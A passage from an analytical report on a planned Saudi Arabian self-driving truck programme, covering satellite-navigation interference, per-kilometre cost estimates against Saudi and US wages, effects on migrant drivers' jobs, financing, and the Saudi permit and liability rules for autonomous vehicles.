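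The truck can also estimate its position from its wheel and motion sensors, but the error grows with distance. Interference with ships in the Gulf typically lasted three to four hours at a time, according to RICS's *Geospatial Professional Practice Update & Latest Regional Developments* (2026), a surveyors' briefing. A truck at 80 km/h covers 240 kilometres in three hours, so an error of 0.5% of the distance would put its estimate off by 1.2 kilometres, enough to miss an exit. The truck could correct the error by recognising bridges and road signs, though some desert stretches have few of either.

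Self-driving taxis kept running in Riyadh during the war, and Uber and the Chinese company WeRide added a route there in the spring, according to Semafor's *Gulf countries roll out more autonomous taxis* (2026). That is mildly encouraging, but a taxi on a short city route has far more landmarks to navigate by than a truck in the desert.

Interference can also disrupt the mobile network, which uses satellite signals to keep time. RICS reports that telecommunications networks in Qatar relied on backup timing for up to 25 minutes during an episode in October 2025. In spring 2026, Finland recorded more interference with both satellite navigation and mobile networks, according to Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026). A Saudi truck could therefore lose its satellite position and its connection to its remote assistants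 at the same time. Applied Intuition has not published how far its trucks could drive without either.

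## Costs, financing and drivers' jobs

A driverless truck saves a driver's pay but needs expensive equipment, so it makes the most financial sense where drivers are well paid. Truck drivers in Saudi Arabia are paid little, and by the estimates below, a driverless truck there would cost about as much per kilometre as an ordinary truck with one driver, and slightly more than an ordinary truck shared by two drivers. At US pay rates, it would be much cheaper than either.

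### What a truck costs

Al Majalla estimates that a new heavy tractor unit costs $150,000 to $220,000, and that the sensors, computers and backup systems for self-driving add $100,000 to $150,000. It gives a total of up to $350,000 before import and adaptation costs, although its two upper figures add up to $370,000. At $350,000 each, 1,000 trucks would cost $350 million and 5,000 would cost $1.75 billion, excluding yards and staff.

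Developers rarely publish prices that could be used to check Al Majalla's estimates. Applied Intuition has not published a price for its equipment, and Aurora's finance chief declined at an investor event to say what it costs to fit out a truck, according to the transcript in *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference* (2025). Al Majalla's estimates are similar to those of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which puts an American tractor at about $200,000 and the technology at $125,000 to $150,000, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026). Goldman expects the technology to cost $35,000 to $40,000 by 2035. Aurora says its second-generation equipment costs at least 50% less than the first, Trucking Dive reported.

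### Cost per kilometre

The cost of running a truck has a yearly part, which shrinks per kilometre as the truck drives farther, and a part that grows with every kilometre:

*cost per kilometre* = (*V* + *S* + *W*) / *K* + *R*

- *V* is the yearly cost of the vehicle, meaning the price of the tractor and any self-driving equipment divided by the years they last.
- *S* is the yearly cost of staff. An ordinary truck needs a driver, and a driverless one needs a share of the remote assistants, inspectors and repair crews.
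- *W* is the yearly cost of software, including updates, maps and the data connection.
- *K* is the number of kilometres driven in a year.
- *R* is the cost of fuel, tyres and maintenance per kilometre.

The midpoints of Al Majalla's ranges are $185,000 for the tractor and $125,000 for the self-driving equipment. This estimate assumes both last eight years or 1.6 million kilometres, whichever comes first. Aurora designed its second-generation equipment to last that distance. Over eight years, the tractor alone costs about $23,000 a year, close to the $24,000 implied by *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), a yearly survey of American hauliers by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI).

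American trucks averaged 85,991 miles (138,000 kilometres) in 2025, according to ATRI. In the example, ordinary use is 140,000 kilometres a year and double use is 280,000.

Heavy trailer drivers in Saudi Arabia earn an average of SAR 3,679 ($981) a month, according to the job site Naukrigulf, which bases the figure on only 24 salaries. The figure is plausible, since a Paylab survey found that 80% of drivers of all kinds there earn between SAR 2,413 and SAR 5,804. Housing, insurance, flights and permits add about SAR 1,300, so a driver costs the employer about SAR 5,000 a month, or $16,000 a year.

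A driverless fleet of 2,000 trucks might need 800 support staff, including the 240 to 400 remote assistants estimated earlier. At an average of $25,000 a year each, they would cost $10,000 a year per truck in double use and half as much in ordinary use. The least certain figure is the cost of software, where $10,000 a year per truck is a guess.

Saudi Aramco raised the price of diesel to SAR 1.79 a litre in January, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Aramco raises diesel prices to SR1.79 per liter* (2026). That is 48 US cents, compared with a world average of $1.19, according to *Saudi Arabia Diesel prices, 09-Feb-2026* (2026). At the Saudi price, a truck that burns 35 litres per 100 kilometres uses 17 cents of fuel per kilometre. Repairs and tyres cost American hauliers 26.5 cents a mile, or 16 cents a kilometre, which brings *R* to 33 cents a kilometre.

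| US cents per kilometre | One driver | Two drivers in shifts | Driverless, ordinary use | Driverless, double use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres a year | 140,000 | 280,000 | 140,000 | 280,000 |
| Truck and self-driving equipment | 17 | 12 | 28 | 19 |
| Staff | 11 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Software | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Fuel, tyres and maintenance | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| **Total with Saudi pay** | **61** | **56** | **72** | **60** |
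| **Total with US pay** | **113** | **108** | **81** | **69** |

Only the pay differs in the last row. American hauliers spent $1.028 a mile on drivers' wages and benefits in 2025, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025*. That is 64 cents a kilometre, or $89,000 a year for an ordinary truck. The row uses the same $89,000 for each member of the support staff.

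Saudi wages are too low for the saving on labour to cover the added costs of a self-driving truck. In ordinary use, removing the driver saves $16,000 a year but adds about $30,600 in equipment, software and support staff. In the United States, removing the driver saves $89,000 and adds $43,400, so the truck pays for itself even if it drives no farther than before. The financial case in Saudi Arabia depends entirely on running each truck for longer every day, which is also possible with two human drivers per truck.

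In double use, the driverless truck costs only 4 cents more than the two-driver truck, a difference well within the error of these estimates. The gap would close if the equipment cost less than about $70,000, or if a driver cost the employer SAR 6,500 a month instead of 5,000. At Goldman's 2035 equipment price of $40,000, the driverless truck would be 2 cents cheaper. Aurora claims that its trucks are at least 15% more fuel-efficient than human-driven trucks, which would save about 2 cents at Saudi fuel prices.

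A driverless truck that runs only between highway yards also needs other trucks to carry its trailers to and from customers. At $50 for each local trip, this would add about 10 cents a kilometre between Jeddah and Riyadh. Direct delivery by the driverless truck would avoid that cost. An ordinary truck can do the whole journey itself, but it covers only 140,000 kilometres a year, partly because it spends time in queues and at loading docks.

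The table leaves out trailers, insurance and interest. Trailers and insurance together cost about 14 cents a kilometre in the United States, but nobody yet knows whether insurers will charge more or less for a driverless truck on Saudi highways. Interest at 6% would add 2 to 4 cents in most columns and nearly 7 for the driverless truck in ordinary use.

A self-driving truck that still has a safety driver costs the most, because its owner pays for both the driver and the equipment. It would cost 83 cents a kilometre in ordinary use. The companies could meet their published target with such trucks, but they would lose money on almost every trip.

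Self-driving trucks must also compete with old trucks on cost. The wartime 22-year limit on a truck's working life was due to end on 25 September, Okaz reported, but hauliers can still buy younger used trucks. A used tractor bought for $50,000 and driven another 700,000 kilometres costs 7 cents a kilometre instead of 17, though it will need more repairs.

### American forecasts and Saudi wages

Goldman estimates that a self-driving truck costs about $8.60 a mile to run today, compared with $2.26 for an ordinary American truck. The bank expects self-driving trucks to become cheaper than ordinary ones in 2028 and to cost as little as $2 a mile by 2035. The figure in the worked example above is far below $8.60 because it assumes a mature fleet of 2,000 trucks, while the companies now running a few dozen spread their costs over very few miles.

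Bot Auto, an American developer, says it has already passed the crossover. In spring 2026 it made its first commercial delivery without a safety driver, a 230-mile trip between Houston and Dallas. It told Axios that the trip cost $1.89 a mile and earned $2.70 a mile. These figures cover a single trip and come from the company's own accounting.

The cost comparison assumes an American driver. ATRI (2026) put the full cost of running an ordinary truck at $2.336 a mile in 2025. Replacing the American driver with one who costs $16,000 a year would cut that to about $1.49, well below the $2 a mile that Goldman forecasts for a self-driving truck nine years from now. Saudi pay and fuel prices would also reduce some of the self-driving truck's costs. Even so, the date when self-driving trucks become competitive in Texas is a poor guide to when they will in Saudi Arabia.

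### Can a truck do twice the work?

Al Majalla says a self-driving truck could work 20 hours a day instead of 8 to 10, which "doubles productivity". Aurora's finance chief made almost the same argument to investors, comparing more than 20 hours a day with fewer than eight.

Some evidence supports it. The American haulier Werner's trucks with Aurora's system averaged over 4,000 miles a week, according to AllInvestView's *Aurora Innovation Inc. Class A Common Stock*. At that rate, each would cover 335,000 kilometres a year, 2.4 times the American average. But Kodiak's driverless trucks in the Permian Basin ran only five to six paid hours a day.

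How much a Saudi haulier would gain depends first on how long a human may drive. Under rules described in Saudi Gazette's *PTA fixes nine-hour workday for truckers* (2017), the limits are:

- 9 hours a day, or 10 in an emergency, at most twice a week
- 56 hours a week and 90 hours a fortnight
- a 45-minute break after every four and a half hours of driving
- 11 hours of rest a day, and 48 hours after each week of continuous work

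The fine for breaking the rules was SAR 2,000 to SAR 5,000, and the authority planned to track every truck electronically. A local newspaper reported these details, citing unnamed sources, and the regulator may have changed them since. If many drivers ignore the limits, a driverless truck has less of an advantage.

A lone driver who obeys them needs almost 24 hours to get from Jeddah to Riyadh: nine hours of driving and a break on the first day, 11 hours of rest, then another three hours of driving. A driverless truck needs 12. What it gains over a fortnight depends on how long it then waits at each end, as this table of the most round trips possible shows:

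| Route and wait at each end | One driver | Two drivers | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh–Jeddah, half an hour | 3.8 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| Riyadh–Jeddah, 6 hours | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Riyadh–Jeddah, 12 hours | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Riyadh–Dammam, 6 hours | 9.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Riyadh–Dammam, 12 hours | 7.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

A truck that leaves Jeddah at eight in the morning reaches Riyadh at eight in the evening, and if the warehouse takes deliveries only during the day, the truck waits 12 hours overnight. Even with long waits, doubling output is realistic between Riyadh and Jeddah. Between Riyadh and Dammam, where driving takes up less of the trip, the gain is 40 to 70%.

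With short waits, a truck could do far more than double the work, but someone has to have the next trailer loaded whenever it arrives, day or night. The owner also needs enough customers. If each truck can do twice the work but the haulier has no more freight than before, it should buy half as many trucks, because the extra capacity would earn nothing.

Driving each truck farther every year also brings limited savings. If both the tractor and its equipment wear out after 1.6 million kilometres, a truck that drives 560,000 kilometres a year lasts less than three years. Doubling the annual distance from 280,000 kilometres to 560,000 would save less than 2 cents a kilometre, nearly all of it on software.

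### Two drivers, or two trailers

Two drivers can keep one truck moving for 180 hours a fortnight within the limits. They can ride together, with one resting while the other drives, or swap at a depot halfway. Swapping lets both sleep in a bed and requires only a depot and a timetable. In the table, two drivers match a driverless truck except on the long route with shorter waits, where a third driver would make up most of the difference.

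Hauliers can hire a second driver next month, whereas the self-driving system still needs years of testing. A driverless truck is more attractive when drivers are hard to find, as they were early in the war. It could also be safer, though nobody has shown that on Saudi roads.

A haulier can also move more freight per driver by using trucks that pull two trailers. On 31 August, the day Humain announced its plan, the TGA said it would issue permits for double-trailer trucks for the first time, though not for hazardous goods, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia introduces permit system for double-trailer trucks to boost road safety* (2026). A second trailer cuts the driver's cost per trailer from 11 cents a kilometre to under 6, so self-driving equipment could save even less.

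### Who would buy the trucks

Humain and Applied Intuition have not announced a business model. Hauliers could buy the trucks outright and pay for updates. The average Saudi haulier has 27 trucks and would need about $8.4 million to replace them all. It would bear the loss if a storm, a software fault or a withdrawn permit idled the trucks. If Applied Intuition stopped supporting the system, the haulier would own $125,000 of useless equipment on every truck. Only large firms are likely to take these risks.

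Charging by the kilometre removes much of the upfront cost. Under Aurora's version, called "driver as a service", the customer buys an ordinary truck built to take the system and pays only when the software drives. In August 2025, Aurora expected to charge 65 to 85 cents a mile, including the equipment. By the following summer its target was over 85 cents, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). The haulier Hirschbach plans to put 500 trucks on this plan in 2027 and 2028, but so far it has signed only a memorandum of understanding.

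Aurora's fee works out at 40 to 53 cents a kilometre. An American haulier whose driver costs 64 cents a kilometre might accept that, but a Saudi haulier who pays a driver 11 cents would not. For a truck that already has two drivers, the service could charge at most 11 cents without raising the haulier's costs, and in the example the equipment, software and support staff cost 15 cents. Applied Intuition would have to be far cheaper than Aurora, or somebody would have to subsidise the service.

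Someone also has to pay for the equipment before any fees come in. For Aurora, the parts maker Continental agreed to spend over $300 million on development and to finance and service the equipment, in return for a payment for every mile driven. Humain could play a similar role in Saudi Arabia. That role would suit an investor better than a company with no trucking experience.

Humain could instead own the trucks and sell transport. Aurora does this now, calling it "transportation as a service". It controls and insures the trucks, and aims to earn over $2 a mile. It expects to move customers to the cheaper driver service from 2027. Selling transport is the simplest arrangement for a factory or an importer, which pays to have goods delivered. But Humain would have to raise up to $1.75 billion for 5,000 trucks, and it would compete with the hauliers who might otherwise become its customers.

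The first few hundred Saudi trucks will probably belong to Humain or another state-linked company, because private hauliers have little reason to go first. Starting this way is expensive. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, Aurora had revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million. Most of a loss that size must come from development costs, which Applied Intuition can spread across customers in other countries and industries.

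### Humain's finances

Humain has to raise money for its data centres while PIF wants to spend less on the companies it owns. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has been explicit about this. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, is preparing to list the company's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Davis pointed out that the listing would come during construction, before most of the money has been spent.

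A listing in 2029 would come just when the truck programme had to grow fastest. Investors who read audited accounts may be less patient with a loss-making fleet than a sovereign fund would be, but they might also pay more for a company with thousands of working trucks.

The oil company Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain, completing the purchase on 2 November and leaving PIF with 51% (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). Aramco is to invest about $2.6 billion in Humain during 2026 and contribute its own computing and digital assets. Humain now aims for 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, up from the 1.9 gigawatts it was planning in September.

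A week later Humain signed loans worth $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The money is for AI processors, substations and grid connections. Humain also wants to raise $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund and at least $10 billion for a venture fund to invest in AI companies.

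Neither Humain nor Applied Intuition has announced funding for the trucks. Humain could probably afford the first ones itself, since 100 trucks at $310,000 each would cost $31 million, little more than 1% of Aramco's payment. Five thousand trucks, at Al Majalla's figure of $1.75 billion, would take two-thirds of that payment. Humain would more likely seek financing from leasing companies or banks. They can resell a tractor if the borrower stops paying, but they would struggle to find a buyer for the self-driving equipment.

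As well as holding its stake, Aramco sets the price of diesel. It charged SAR 0.63 a litre in 2022 and SAR 1.66 in 2025, Finance Middle East reported, and raised the price to SAR 1.79 this year. The increase since 2022 has added about 11 cents a kilometre to the cost of running a truck, as much as a driver costs. A haulier might therefore save more by buying a more efficient engine than by buying a self-driving truck.

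### The drivers

Saudi Arabia has more than 300,000 truck drivers, judging by licences issued, and many are foreign, according to Al Majalla. There seems to be no published breakdown by nationality. The regulator issued its drivers' guide in Arabic, English and Urdu, according to Arab News' *Saudi Transport Authority launches multilingual truck driver guide* (2022), and the use of Urdu suggests that many drivers come from Pakistan or elsewhere in South Asia.

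Pakistan's Bureau of Emigration & Overseas Employment listed a job for a trailer driver in Riyadh at SAR 1,200 to SAR 1,500 ($320 to $400) a month, with free housing, a plane ticket and medical care, but no food. A second listing, for a heavy truck driver, offered SAR 1,200. These wages are less than half of Naukrigulf's average, possibly because new recruits earn less than drivers already in the country, or because the listings leave out extra pay for each trip. If SAR 1,350 is closer to the norm, the two-driver truck costs 51 cents a kilometre instead of 56, which further weakens the financial case for driverless trucks.

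There is little recent evidence on drivers' living conditions. In a 2010 press release about their appeal to a migrants' rights group, Filipino drivers described living in makeshift barracks and sleeping under their trailers on the road (Bulatlat, *OFW Trailer Drivers in Saudi Tell Their Deplorable Situation*). In November 2025, Amnesty International reported that migrants who built the Riyadh Metro had paid exorbitant recruitment fees, worked in dangerous heat and earned very little. Truck drivers are a different group, but any who borrowed to pay such a fee would be in serious trouble if they lost their jobs early.

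Long-distance driving jobs between the big hubs would go first, because the software can do that part of the work. In the worked example, each driverless truck covers the distance of two ordinary ones. Two thousand would therefore replace about 4,000 drivers, or 1.3% of the total, and 5,000 would replace 10,000, or 3.3%. Truck trips rose by a third in a year, so hauliers could absorb this by recruiting fewer people abroad rather than dismissing anyone. But if the government's target for a quarter of all goods vehicles meant 125,000 driverless trucks, the same arithmetic would remove 250,000 jobs, most of the workforce.

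Many of the replacement jobs would also be driving jobs. The 2,000 trucks would carry about 590,000 loads a year, and with transfer yards each load needs a local trip at both ends. If a local driver makes three trips a day, those trips would employ about 1,400 people. Including the 800 support staff, the fleet would create around 2,200 jobs and remove 4,000. Local drivers would sleep at home, or at least in the same place every night, which is better than a week on the road.

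Al Majalla lists remote monitoring, maintenance, digital mapping, accident analysis and cybersecurity among the new jobs that might suit Saudis. Pay is the main obstacle to hiring citizens for the existing driving jobs. Saudis in the private sector earned an average of SAR 9,600 a month in 2023, according to *National Labor Observatory* (2023), a release from the state's Human Resources Development Fund (HRDF). That is 2.6 times Naukrigulf's average for trailer drivers and eight times the lower Pakistani offer.

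Remote assistance would suit Saudis best because it is indoors and needs fluent Arabic for calls with the police, although it means 12-hour shifts, half of them at night. The engineering jobs would pay well, but there would be few of them, and Applied Intuition would have to train people or hire them from other technology companies. Inspecting tyres and coupling trailers in 45°C heat is closer to the work that migrants do now, and employers would probably hire migrants for those jobs too. The driverless truck already costs 4 cents a kilometre more than the two-driver truck, and paying all 800 support staff the Saudi average of SAR 9,600 a month would add just under 1 cent.

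## Permits, proof of safety and liability

By the time Humain announced its plan, Saudi Arabia had written many of the rules a driverless truck would need. Technical rules for the vehicles took effect in spring 2026. In June, the Interior Ministry made the owners of fully self-driving vehicles responsible for their crashes. The authorities have applied these rules to robotaxis in Riyadh, but they do not seem to have announced a permit for self-driving heavy trucks on public highways.

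### From test truck to paid service

| Step | Authority | What it deals with | Does it cover heavy trucks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | SASO, the standards body | Design, testing and crash reporting | Yes, explicitly |
| Road code SHC 801 | General Authority for Roads | Road surfaces, markings and roadside equipment | It covers the roads they would use |
| Supervised pilot | TGA | Trials on public roads within set limits | The best-known pilot used taxis |
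| Driving permit | TGA process | Permission to run a service | No truck permit announced |

According to Gibson Dunn's *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles in Saudi Arabia* (2026), operators had to show that they met both the SASO rules and SHC 801, and take part in a TGA pilot, before deploying vehicles. The pilot combines supervised tests, the operator's own assessments and checks on the technology. The steps overlap, and the TGA was already applying the SASO rules in pilots before those rules took effect.

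The roads authority published a first draft of SHC 801 in November 2023, according to Al Tamimi's *Driving into Saudi Arabia’s autonomous vehicle future*. The code now covers physical and digital infrastructure, road operations, cybersecurity and pilot projects, according to Mondaq's *Driving into the future*. It requires road layers that resist rutting, because self-driving vehicles tend to follow exactly the same line in a lane. This requirement matters especially for trucks. The code also calls for roadside equipment that sends data to vehicles, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia updates road code to support autonomous vehicles and smart mobility* (2025). Installing it along all 950 kilometres between Riyadh and Jeddah would be a large project, and Humain and Applied Intuition have not said whether their trucks would need it.

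### What SASO requires of a truck

SASO's *Technical Regulation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles that carry people or goods. It includes "hub-to-hub" vehicles, which run on a fixed route between two points, much like a truck working between two highway yards. The official gazette published the regulation on 31 October 2025. It had to take effect within 180 days, by 29 April 2026, and suppliers had up to a year from publication to make their products comply.

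The regulation allows trucks without a driver's seat and exempts them from the frontal crash test meant to protect people in the cab. But where an ordinary truck relies on a driver's muscles as a backup, for example in the secondary brakes, the manufacturer must provide another source of power.

A truck that keeps its driver's seat counts as "dual-mode" and may switch between manual and fully self-driving mode only when stopped. Read literally, this rule would prevent a safety driver from taking over at 80 km/h. The TGA's pilots presumably work differently, since they have safety officers on board to intervene. Humain and Applied Intuition would still need to settle whether a driver can take over while the truck is moving before they go from pilot trucks to approved ones with people in the cab.

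To approve a truck, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents, audits its safety management and runs or witnesses tests. The tests depend on the truck's operating limits. On a highway, they include staying in lane for at least five minutes, merging, passing a toll station, and following a vehicle that brakes to a stop. In another test, the vehicle ahead swerves, revealing a stationary one, much like the example of the broken-down pickup. The manufacturer must also show that the system works with any permitted load.

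One test concerns a car that cuts in ahead of the truck. The truck must avoid a crash if the time left before impact, at the two vehicles' current speeds, is at least:

*T* = *v*/2*b* + *r* + *s*/2

Here *v* is the difference in speed and *b* is the truck's hardest braking. The brakes start to act after *r* = 0.1 seconds and take another *s* = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. For a difference of 60 km/h, SASO's table gives 1.64 seconds, which implies braking at 6 m/s². The loaded truck in Isuzu's slides can brake at only about 5.5 m/s² and would need 1.77 seconds. A heavy truck could therefore fail a test that a car passes easily, unless its operator lowered its top speed. SASO applies the limit in all weather, so the truck would have to drive even slower on a slippery road.

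The regulation lists rain, snow, fog and light among the conditions a system must recognise, but not dust. Snow may be listed because much of the text resembles the European Union's 2022 rules. The list is not exhaustive, and a manufacturer must show that the vehicle stays under control in any condition within its operating limits, including conditions the authority has not tested. This requirement covers blowing dust if a truck's limits include it.

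Software updates may cause more trouble. Under one article, any change that is not cosmetic cancels a vehicle's certificate and requires a new application. Under an annex, however, manufacturers are expected to update the software and must have a process for doing so safely. Only SASO may interpret the regulation. If it took the article literally, Applied Intuition could need a new certificate for each substantial improvement to its driving system.

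It is also unclear who the "manufacturer" would be. An importer or distributor who alters a vehicle in a way that affects its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the partners imported ordinary trucks and fitted the self-driving equipment in Riyadh, those duties could fall on whichever partner imported them rather than on the original truck maker.

### What the authorities have permitted so far

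The main test of the Saudi system has been a robotaxi pilot in Riyadh, which began in July 2025 with WeRide, Uber and the local company AiDriver. The taxis served 13 pick-up and drop-off points in seven areas, including two airport terminals, and drove on highways and city streets. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia launches first pilot phase of self-driving vehicles in Riyadh* (2025) reported that a safety officer would ride in every vehicle for the whole 12-month pilot.

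The TGA reported in late October that the pilot had been completed successfully after about three months, with more than 1,000 users, according to Gibson Dunn. WeRide received the first self-driving permit. These results show that a company can get through the Saudi process quickly, but they are weak evidence of safety because the user count doesn't measure the distance driven or how often the officers had to intervene. A TGA spokesman said people would stay on board in later phases, depending on test results, according to Argaam's *TGA mulls expanding self-driving car rollout beyond Riyadh*.

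Freight has had a smaller role. The TGA has launched a pilot of self-driving delivery vehicles for residential and commercial areas, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi TGA launches autonomous delivery vehicle pilot program*. Saudi Gazette's *TGA invites applications from companies for operating autonomous vehicles* (2025) reported that the TGA opened its pilot programme to applications from other companies in September 2025. Applying to that programme looks like the obvious way for Humain to introduce its trucks.

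The TGA sponsored the launch of a heavy truck with self-driving features in the kingdom on 4 June 2026, together with the logistics company Ismail Abudawood, Procter & Gamble and the technology firm Hyperview. The truck runs on hydrogen and has a stated range of up to 1,500 kilometres, enough to drive from Jeddah to Riyadh but not to return without refuelling.

There is no good evidence that this truck has driven itself on a public road. Leaders MENA described "multi-level autonomous driving capabilities", which could mean anything from driver assistance to Level 4. Truck & Fleet Middle East's *Saudi Arabia launches first autonomous hydrogen-powered heavy-duty truck* gave a similar account. Neither mentions a self-driven trip, a route or a permit. In its own announcement, the TGA called the truck "equipped with autonomous driving technologies", a weaker claim than the headlines.

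Developers can start testing away from traffic. The government and the university KAUST have set up a closed test site of 1.56 square kilometres, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches Future Mobility Sandbox at KAUST*. The site may be large enough for basic braking tests with a loaded truck, but the partners will need a highway pilot to test long-distance driving in traffic.

### The owner as driver

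The interior minister approved the June amendments to the regulations under the Saudi traffic law, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia establishes legal framework for self-driving vehicles*, and they took effect on 12 June 2026. The traffic department said the amendments would let vehicles travel and make driving decisions without a driver present, Okaz reported.

When a fully self-driving vehicle operates without human intervention, its owner takes on the driver's usual duties, such as obeying road signs and official instructions and driving properly around emergency vehicles. The owner is also liable for accidents as if driving the vehicle, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Saudi Arabia's latest AV amendments* (2026). Because there is no driver to authorise, the usual rules on authorising someone to drive do not apply.

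The draft that Okaz published made the driver responsible for obeying the rules of the road if a self-driving vehicle had one, and the owner responsible if the vehicle operated without human intervention. If the final text does the same, the safety driver in one of the first Humain trucks, rather than the haulier, would be responsible for traffic violations. That seems harsh on someone hired to watch a machine, particularly if the software caused the violation too quickly for the driver to react.

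Under the amendments, owners also need the authorities' approval to take a self-driving vehicle off the register. Addleshaw Goddard sees this as a way for regulators to keep track of who is responsible for each vehicle. It could also slow down a haulier or bank that wants to scrap or export a used truck.

### A crash caused by a software error

Suppose a trucking company owns a driverless truck that runs on another company's software. In blowing dust, the software classifies a stationary pickup as empty road. The truck hits the pickup and badly injures two people. Compensation and repairs come to SAR 5 million, an illustrative figure.

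The injured people claim against the haulier, which the law treats as the driver. They should only have to show that the truck was at fault, as they would with a human driver, and not which part of the software failed. This helps them because they have no practical way to examine a neural network.

The haulier's insurer then pays all but an excess of, say, SAR 100,000, which the haulier pays. The insurer pays only if the policy covers a truck with no licensed driver, so the haulier would need to check the wording before the truck's first trip.

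Next, the haulier and its insurer try to recover the money from the software supplier. A contract can require the supplier to reimburse losses caused by its software, but suppliers usually want to cap the amount. If the cap is SAR 3 million, the haulier and its insurer bear the remaining SAR 2 million. The insurer would probably recover some of that through higher premiums.

The supplier may also dispute the cause, arguing that the haulier left the sensors dirty, skipped an update or attached a trailer with worn brakes. The supplier is likely to hold most of the data needed to settle the dispute, so a careful haulier would insist on access to the recordings, an independent expert, and a clear list of who cleans, inspects and updates what. It would also want compensation for the days its other trucks stand idle while engineers look for the fault.

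Even a good contract protects the haulier only if the supplier can pay what it owes. If the supplier went bankrupt, the haulier would still be liable to the injured people. The supplier could carry insurance for these claims, but the same fault might cause crashes in several hauliers' trucks, so one policy limit might have to cover many claims.

Addleshaw Goddard expects hauliers and other fleet owners to negotiate contracts of this kind, because the amendments do not distinguish between a vehicle's owner and the developer of its driving system. A haulier that buys trucks and pays for the software by the kilometre is therefore liable for driving it does not control. If Humain owns the fleet and sells transport, Humain is liable instead, which gives small hauliers good reason to prefer that arrangement.

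### How Dubai divides responsibility

Unlike the Saudi amendments, Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 separates the operator of self-driving vehicles from the agent that distributes them. The operator must own the vehicles and is liable for the harm they cause. The agent needs its own permit from Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority and is responsible for the driving system, according to Addleshaw Goddard. An injured person still claims against the operator, but the regulator can also hold the agent to account for the software. Saudi Arabia has product rules for manufacturers and importers, but its traffic regulations have no equivalent of the agent.

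Dubai also requires approval before one operator transfers a vehicle to another, while the Saudi rule concerns deregistration. A 2025 decision added detailed duties for Dubai's operators, which must provide evidence of compliance under continuous monitoring, according to PwC's *Dubai Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Law and recent regulatory developments* (2026).

Abu Dhabi issued permits for vehicles with nobody on board in November 2025, and UAE federal traffic law now covers the testing, inspection and licensing of self-driving vehicles (Bracewell, 2026). A Saudi truck that crossed into the UAE at Al-Batha would come under these rules, so its owner could not simply reuse a contract written for Saudi roads.

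### What happens after a crash

In September 2026, Al Majalla wrote that Saudi regulators still had to develop a framework for liability, including how to investigate an algorithm's decision. The amendments had already settled in June at least who is liable to the injured person. The criticism about investigations is fair, although the SASO rules supply some of the evidence an investigator would need.

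Under those rules, a self-driving truck must record when the system was switched on, when it requested remote help, what instruction it received, when it began an emergency manoeuvre and when it detected a collision or a fault. Each entry includes the place, the time to within one second and the software version. The records must survive a crash. The regulation recommends room for 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use.

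This log could show that the software was driving and that it braked too late, but not necessarily why. The required entries don't include camera or lidar recordings, or the intermediate results that could reveal whether the network had detected the pickup. A rule that trucks keep the last minute of sensor data after a crash would help a great deal.

The manufacturer must report serious crashes to the approval authority without delay and file a wider safety report every year. SASO states that crash reports are meant to improve safety, not to assign blame. That encourages companies to be frank, but someone still has to determine fault. The police and the accident assessor Najm do this for ordinary crashes, but for self-driving trucks they would need new skills and access to the supplier's data.

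Several other questions remain:

- If a remote assistant gave bad advice just before a crash, did the truck still operate "without human intervention"? If not, it is unclear whether the owner or the assistant should answer.
- Traffic penalties now extend to owners, according to Kurrant's *Saudi Arabia Amends Traffic Law to Assign Legal Liability*. But a company cannot go to jail, so the government would need to say whether a manager could face detention in its place.
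- A fault in the shared software could make every truck unsafe. SASO can order a recall, but neither set of rules spells out how quickly the authorities should ground a fleet, or what evidence would allow it to return.

### Building a safety case

To grant a permit, a regulator must judge that the truck is safe enough. Developers usually argue this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. It starts with a broad claim, for example that the truck is safe between Riyadh and Jeddah at up to 80 km/h in clear weather. It then breaks this into smaller claims that engineers can test, such as that the truck always stops for a stationary vehicle in its lane, or that it can still steer after a motor fails.

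SASO asks for much the same thing, which it calls a "safety concept". The truck must not expose people to more risk than a human-driven vehicle doing comparable work. SASO doesn't set a number, so the manufacturer chooses the measure and the target, taking into account crash data, where they exist, and the performance of vehicles driven with skill and care. Careful drivers crash less than average ones, so a self-driving truck could be safer than today's average Saudi truck and still be less safe than one driven carefully.

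Safety evidence normally builds up in stages, starting with simulation. SASO does not allow approval based on simulation alone, and it requires the manufacturer to compare its simulations with real measurements and estimate the remaining error. Applied Intuition would therefore have to show the Saudi authorities the kind of accuracy figures it has not published.

Supervised driving comes next. After each takeover, engineers simulate what the truck would have done without the safety driver, to see whether the takeover prevented a crash or was unnecessary. The number of actual crashes during this stage is a poor guide to driverless safety because it depends on the safety driver as well as the software.

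After that, a developer might remove the driver from a few trucks on one route in good conditions, and loosen those limits as the evidence grows. Crash rates come last because measuring them takes the most driving. They are also the most convincing evidence, since they can reveal dangers the engineers never thought to test for.

### How much driving would prove it

If fatal crashes happen at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of having none over a distance *D* is *e*^(−*rD*), which falls to 5% when *rD* is about 3. A fleet that drives 3/*r* kilometres without a fatal crash has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is below *r*, a result statisticians call the "rule of three".

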